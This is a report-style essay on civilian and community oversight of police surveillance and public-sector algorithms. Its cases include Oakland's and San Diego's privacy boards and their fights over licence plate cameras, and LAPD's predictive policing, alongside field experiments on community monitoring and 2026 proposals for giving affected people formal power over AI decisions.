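Police in Palm Springs, California, created a citizen oversight board in August 2026 to address concerns about licence plate cameras. According to *Palm Springs Police create citizen oversight board for Flock cameras* (Avila, 2026), the board's five members include critics of police surveillance, but the department has not named them. Residents therefore can't ask the members what they advised or judge whom they represent.

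#### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland's commission grew out of opposition from residents and civil liberties groups to a 2013 city plan to connect more than 700 cameras, including some at schools and public housing, to a central surveillance hub. The council then restricted the project to the port and airport, and in 2016 it made the commission permanent. Under the city's ordinance, a department that wants a surveillance technology must first give the commission an impact report and a proposed policy. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one.

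The commission has changed how the police work. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that at the commission's second meeting, a deputy chief explained in public for the first time how officers located people with devices that imitate phone masts, which police had used since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and annual reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, which the council later ended. Oakland banned its own use of face recognition in 2019 and software that predicts crime in 2021.

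Most of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's work is less dramatic than refusing a system. Its *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that when police presented a tool for analysing call records in 2024, the commission added a rule that staff must delete the data after the final right to appeal. Such changes can prevent real harm.

The commission has had less success with licence plate readers, cameras that record passing cars and let police search where a car has been. In February 2021 it recommended suspending the police readers for two years because the department had not produced the annual audits promised in its own policy. A council committee told the police to hand over the documents instead. In August the department admitted it had done no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. The records it supplied showed that the FBI had more access than the policy allowed, and the department acknowledged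 keeping data for two years instead of six months.

The commission's chair, Brian Hofer, had been asking for records since 2019. He sued the city as a private citizen, using a clause in the ordinance that lets anyone sue. This right may be more powerful than the right to advise, since a court can order the police to produce a document. Hofer concluded that civilian boards can't work without an inspector general whose staff can examine records for them.

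In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with the camera company Flock Safety. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) says members raised concerns about data sharing and whether they could trust the company. A council committee then split 2–2 after more than 100 people signed up to speak, most of them opponents. In December the full council approved the contract 7–1, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*.

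Eight months later, Oakland had still not signed the Flock contract. A local reporter interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) had confirmed this with the police but did not know the reason. The roughly 300 existing cameras stayed in use and recorded about 638 million plate readings in 2025. The planned additions, such as 40 or more cameras that police could turn and zoom, had not appeared. Opponents had lost the vote but avoided most of what they opposed, at least for a time, though the commission can hardly be credited with that.

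#### San Diego's two camera systems

San Diego has shut down two networks of streetlight cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to measure traffic and parking. Police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the streetlights contained cameras, and officers started using the footage in 2018. Residents, civil rights groups and technology experts formed the TRUST SD Coalition to oppose this, and the city shut the cameras off in 2020. This account comes from a San Diego Union-Tribune article, *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), which PANA, a member of the coalition, republished.

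In 2022, San Diego passed an ordinance requiring a Privacy Advisory Board to review surveillance technology. The board's first large case was a police proposal for 500 new streetlight cameras with license plate readers. In June 2023, the members present voted unanimously to send the council a critical 15-page analysis and recommend rejection, according to OB Rag's *San Diego’s Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). Two members who had drafted an opinion in favour were absent. According to a draft of the board's memo, the police had not supplied critical information that the ordinance required. The council approved the cameras 7–2 in August.

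The council had also weakened the ordinance the month before. The City of San Diego's *SDPD receives City Council approval* (2023) says the amendment narrowed the definition of surveillance technology and gave the city more time to comply. Departments got three more years to put existing tools through review. The council had a practical reason for the extension, since the city would probably have had to pause some tools that staff used daily, but residents had to wait much longer for the oversight the ordinance was meant to provide.

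In November 2025 the board advised the police to stop using the plate readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules. A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice. In December the full council approved 54 police technology policies in one evening, 52 of them unanimously, and voted 5–3 to keep the plate readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). The board still had some influence. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police agreed to accept or consider most of its recommendations, though agreeing to "consider" them could commit the police to very little.

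The police had a case for keeping the cameras, which they credited with helping in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests. They also said that vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024, but this is weak evidence because the National Insurance Crime Bureau recorded a fall of about 17% across the United States in the same year. The arrest figure is more persuasive, though it doesn't show how many of those arrests police would have made without the cameras.

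On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. Two members who had supported it had changed their minds that autumn. One cited residents' fear that immigration agents would use the data. The other withdrew his support after reports, four days before the vote, that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. The mayor said he would not use his veto. These details come from a KPBS report in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026).

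The board had opposed the cameras from the start, but it did not expose the misuse that seems to have decided the vote. The ordinance helped opponents by requiring the council to review each technology every year. This gave them a scheduled date on which the council could cancel, so they did not have to persuade anyone to reopen the question. The council president moved that date forward by a month.

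#### How often boards refuse

Between 2021 and 2025, Oakland's and San Diego's boards recommended against license plate readers four times, and the elected councils did not follow any of the recommendations. These were the most disputed cases, so councils probably follow the boards' advice more often in ordinary ones.

*Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet by the campaign group Secure Justice, reports that councils and county boards in seven Californian cities and counties with such ordinances had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using existing equipment. By its figures, the seven places had introduced roughly 190 policies, more than 130 of them in one county. Most passed after several amendments.

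Secure Justice gave Portland these numbers to show that oversight is practical, but they could also be used to argue that boards don't stop harmful systems. The count doesn't settle the question, because departments may drop weak proposals before a board sees them, and amendments may remove a policy's worst features. The fact sheet is less convincing where Secure Justice takes the absence of disciplinary action as a sign that staff follow the rules, because Hofer, who ran the group, had sued Oakland's police four months earlier for breaking them.

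The West Midlands committee shows that an advisory body can refuse to support a project when claims about its accuracy have proved wrong. The police force and its commissioner set up the committee in 2019, with members from fields such as law, computing and community work. In 2020 it considered software meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. The developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%, but then found an error in how they had prepared the data. After they corrected it, accuracy was below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support the project in that form, and the developers did not deploy it.

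The developers found that fault themselves, but the committee made them report it to people outside the project who could publicly reject the software. Such a committee would find it harder to reject software that worked. The committee's members are also mostly specialists, and the people the police score have no vote on who joins.

German employees who have a works council have a stronger right, because their employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring their behaviour or performance until the council agrees. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Since 2021 the law has also made it easier for councils to hire an outside expert, paid by the employer, when they assess AI. Employees can therefore use the council to get technical evidence and delay the system until someone responds to that evidence.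 These rights do little for rejected applicants, who can't vote in works council elections.

### Predictive policing in Los Angeles

From 2011 the Los Angeles police ran a programme called LASER, which marked areas for extra patrols and kept lists of "chronic offenders". Analysts gave people points for things like gang membership, being on parole or a past arrest with a handgun, and added a point each time an officer stopped and questioned them. The department also used PredPol, commercial software that predicted where crimes would happen.

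The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group based in the neighbourhoods that police watched most closely, campaigned against both. Its 2018 report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, drew on police documents and residents' accounts. The coalition objected that each stop added points to a person's score, and a higher score gave officers a reason to stop that person again. For example, two men on parole might start with five points each, but one lives where LASER has sent extra patrols. If officers stop him six times without finding anything, he has 11 points and the other man still has five.

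The coalition's pressure led the Police Commission to hold a public hearing in July 2018 and ask its inspector general for a review. The inspector general could examine police records that the coalition had to sue for. The review, published in March 2019, found that officers had chosen people for the lists inconsistently. About 44% of the people listed as chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. The department's data were too poor for the inspector general to establish whether either programme reduced crime.

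Residents knew that officers kept stopping the same people, and the coalition used the scoring rules to explain why. But only someone with the full lists could count how many "chronic offenders" had hardly any record of violence. The inspector general also found that the police had no good evidence of a benefit, which neither side could have learned from experience.

The inspector general recommended clearer criteria, better records and more oversight, whereas the coalition wanted the programmes ended. The police had suspended the lists in August 2018 and ended LASER in April 2019. They dropped PredPol a year later, citing the cost during the pandemic. The coalition argued that the department's next data-driven strategy kept much of the old approach under a new name. Even so, this is one of the clearer cases of a community campaign and an official audit achieving more together than either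 could alone. The campaign led to the audit, which produced figures that the department found hard to dispute.

### What field experiments on community monitoring found

The Los Angeles police might have ended LASER without the coalition, and San Diego's council might have kept its cameras if police had not misused them. To find out what community oversight causes, researchers need to compare similar places with and without it. Nobody has made this comparison for algorithms, but economists and political scientists have made it for roads and clinics.

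#### Roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. He told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In other randomly chosen sets of villages, he sent residents hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the spending, and in some of these villages he also sent anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate each road's actual cost, which Olken compared with the village's reported spending.

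Making audits certain cut the share of spending that went missing from about 28% to 19%. Inviting villagers to meetings raised attendance but had little average effect on missing money. The invitations reduced the amount missing from wages, but not from materials. Workers know whether they were paid, but few villagers can tell how much gravel is under a road, and no one villager gains much by finding out.

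The forms reduced missing spending when schools sent them home with children, but not when neighbourhood heads gave them out, probably because the heads could choose whom to ask. The audits were not a complete success either, because where villages expected one, more relatives of project officials got jobs on the road, a form of favouritism that the auditors were less likely to penalise.

#### Clinics in Uganda

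*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) reports the best-known success of community monitoring, a trial with 50 rural clinics in Uganda and the communities around them. In half of the communities, chosen at random, residents received a report card comparing their clinic with others. Residents and staff discussed it separately, then met and agreed on a plan that residents would monitor. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the other communities, and outpatient visits were 20% higher.

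The researchers and a colleague later tested a cheaper version that encouraged residents to take part without giving them information on their clinic's performance. It had no effect on care or health. The researchers suggest that the report cards helped people distinguish problems that staff could fix, such as missing work, from those they couldn't, such as a shortage of government-supplied drugs.

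Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019) then ran a much larger trial modelled on the first, with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, they report modest improvements in treatment quality and patient satisfaction, but child deaths did not fall and people did not use the centres more. They found no evidence that residents' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment.

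| Trial | What changed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Olken, 608 villages | Certain government audit | Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points |
| Olken, same trial | Invitations and comment forms | Little average change in missing spending |
| Björkman and Svensson, 50 clinics | Report cards, meetings and a shared plan | Child deaths 33% lower; outpatient visits 20% higher |
| Raffler and colleagues, 376 health centres | A closely similar programme | Modestly better treatment; no change in child deaths or visits |

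The larger trial deserves more weight. With only 25 clinics in each group of the first trial, a few communities with unusually many or few deaths could have changed the result a lot. The second trial also had less room for improvement, because fewer Ugandan children were dying by then. Either way, a government that copied the programme today shouldn't expect to cut child deaths by a third.

#### India's social audits

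India's rural employment programme guarantees paid work, and officials have often claimed wages for people who did not work. Andhra Pradesh trains residents, many from families employed through the programme, to check the official records door to door. The residents read out their findings at a public hearing, where officials must respond.

*Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) follows the audit reports of 300 village councils over several rounds. The amount lost in each wage irregularity declined modestly, but irregularities involving materials, which are harder to detect, increased. The study was not an experiment, so other changes could explain these trends. The auditors uncovered a great deal of missing money, but the state recovered little of it. Few of the officials the auditors held responsible lost their jobs or faced prosecution.

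### What carries over to software

Like the gravel in the Indonesian study, software is harder for affected people to check than wages are. A claimant can tell that a payment has stopped, but she can't see a model's error rates. The Indonesian result therefore suggests using official auditors with access to records to find hidden disparities, and affected people to report faults that reach them directly. The school result is a reason to have a claimants' group collect complaints, rather than the benefits office whose software is in question.

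The cheaper Ugandan programme suggests that meetings may achieve little if residents are given nothing to examine. A panel reviewing housing software could receive the selection rates for each district, the number of appeals and the results for similar cities. However, the larger Ugandan trial suggests that information and meetings alone may not change much.

The comparison has limits because villagers can watch a road being built, whereas a company can change its software overnight. But an engineer who corrects one line of code can help everyone at once, while each Ugandan clinic had to improve separately. Community oversight of software could therefore fail more often and still be worthwhile when it succeeds, but this is a guess that no trial has tested.

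No published trial has yet randomly assigned community oversight to some AI systems and not to others. The nearest project is at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Kumar and Khullar's *Social Audits of AI* describes a pilot planned for 2026 with Noora Health, a health care organisation. The pilot adapts the steps of Indian social audits: gathering information, verifying records, helping people make claims, holding a public hearing and resolving the complaints. It does not use random assignment, and the project's slides give no results.

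Such a trial would be awkward to design. Suppose 60 benefits offices use the same software and researchers give panels to 30 of them. If one panel finds a fault and the supplier corrects it, all 60 offices improve, and the comparison shows no difference even though the panel worked. Researchers could instead compare agencies that use separate systems, but there may be too few of them. Or they could keep the 60 offices and measure what each office controls, such as how quickly it answers a complaint, whether it repays people, and how many reported faults independent reviewers confirm.

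They could also test the panel's powers separately by giving a third of the offices no panel, a third a panel that only advises, and a third a panel that can demand records and a written answer within 30 days. The evidence from Oakland suggests that comparing the last two groups would be most useful.

### Representatives and ledgers

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to give affected people more formal influence. In June, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, by Anna Lenhart, proposed that federal agencies recruit and train "decision subject representatives", people whose lives AI decisions affect. The proposal is modelled on a programme at the Food and Drug Administration, which began including patients in its drug reviews after AIDS activists demanded a say.

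Lenhart suggests two pilot programs. In one, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, would include representatives when agencies buy AI for important decisions. In the other, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would include them when it develops standards. Congress could add similar schemes to new laws.

Procurement is a good place to start because a representative who raises a problem before an agency signs the contract can easily ask for another product or none. The two agencies are already working together on how to test AI before the government uses it, so representatives could help choose what the tests measure. Someone who had lost home-care hours might ask the supplier to run the software on ten people with unusual conditions. An Arkansas official might have made the same request in 2016 if anyone had thought of it.

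But employers and local bodies that don't buy through the federal government make many of the decisions Lenhart has in mind, such as who gets a job or a housing voucher. The standards institute's guidance is mostly voluntary. Lenhart acknowledges the danger of participation washing. The proposal would be stronger if an agency that rejected a representative's objection had to publish its reasons before buying the system.

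The same week, the federation published a companion memo for American states, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), in which Ozer and Hirsch argue that officials should first ask whether to use AI at all. San Diego shows that a city can still ask this years after approving a system.

Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a Participation Ledger that would link each person's contribution to the change it caused and to a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose residents complain that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a planned square. Staff would record the complaint, correct the system and save a set of prompts with instructions for judging the results. They would rerun the prompts on every new version. If a later version failed, an authorised community steward could use a "capability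 voucher" to pause that function until staff fixed it.

The repeatable test is the best part of the idea. Arkansas could have kept the records of people with diabetes or cerebral palsy whose care hours its software had miscalculated, and tested every new version on those records. The state could then have kept checking for the same harm after the people who reported it had moved on, with little work each time. Such a test only catches faults that someone has already found, so people would still need to look for new ones.

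The voucher is less certain to work because it applies only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, and according to the paper, the ledger is not a legal instrument. A city could include the right to pause the software in its contract with a supplier, but it would still need a rule for when a pause also stops people's payments. For a benefits system, a sensible rule might be to return to the previous version and keep paying people in the meantime.

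No public body has used the ledger in a live system. Mushkani checked how much of the information it requires was already in the documents of four urban AI projects. Three described fully how they had recruited people, but only one gave the terms of payment, and none fully traced participants' contributions to particular changes. Mushkani also warns that organisations might fill in the fields without giving up any power, and that a detailed record could expose participants to surveillance.

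### Who is to blame for a shared decision

Giving an affected group more power also makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can blame the others, and the public may find nobody to hold to account. A community board adds volunteers to the people who contribute to the decision.

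Oakland's experience suggests that deployers value a board's approval partly as protection. The Secure Justice fact sheet quotes a city parking manager who said the commission's endorsement helped his proposals "sail through the City Council". The fact sheet adds that the endorsement reassured the public and the council. That reassurance is justified if the commission saw all the relevant records, but in 2021 commissioners said they could not trust the police to give them complete information. If they had approved the plate readers based on what they had seen, the department could have cited their approval after the missing audits came to light.

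The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has opposed ordinances like Oakland's partly because, it argues, they give surveillance an official route to approval. This worry is reasonable, since only one of roughly 190 policies was permanently rejected. But the coalition's alternative, pressure from outside, gives nobody a routine right to see a department's plans, and Oakland's commission obtained the warrant rule for phone tracking by working inside the system.

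Blame should depend on what people knew and what they could have done. If a council overrules an advisory panel's objections and installs cameras, the panel is not responsible for them. A panel does share some of the responsibility if it had a veto and full records and still approved a system with an obvious fault. The deployer is more to blame even then, because it chose the system, ran it every day and could have switched it off. If approval shifted the blame to the panel, a company could avoid responsibility by inviting unpaid residents to vote.

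A board that refuses a system can face blame too. A month before the vote, San Diego's mayor said that restricting plate readers would make life easier for criminals. If a volunteer panel could ban the readers and police then failed to solve a murder, reporters might ask its members whether a camera would have caught the killer. Elected councillors accept that risk when they stand for office, and voters can remove them. That is a fair argument for leaving the final decision on citywide policing to a council, especially as other residents may want the cameras.

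The risk of shifting responsibility onto a community board is a weaker argument against letting affected people pause a system. A 60-day pause, after which elected officials must decide in public, would leave responsibility with the officials while preventing them from ignoring an objection. Each approval could also list the records the board saw, the questions it considered and the members who disagreed, and expire after a year. The deployer could then not claim the board's approval if it had hidden an audit or later used the software for something else. Any law creating such a board should state that the deployer remains legally liable and protect members from being sued for advice they gave honestly.
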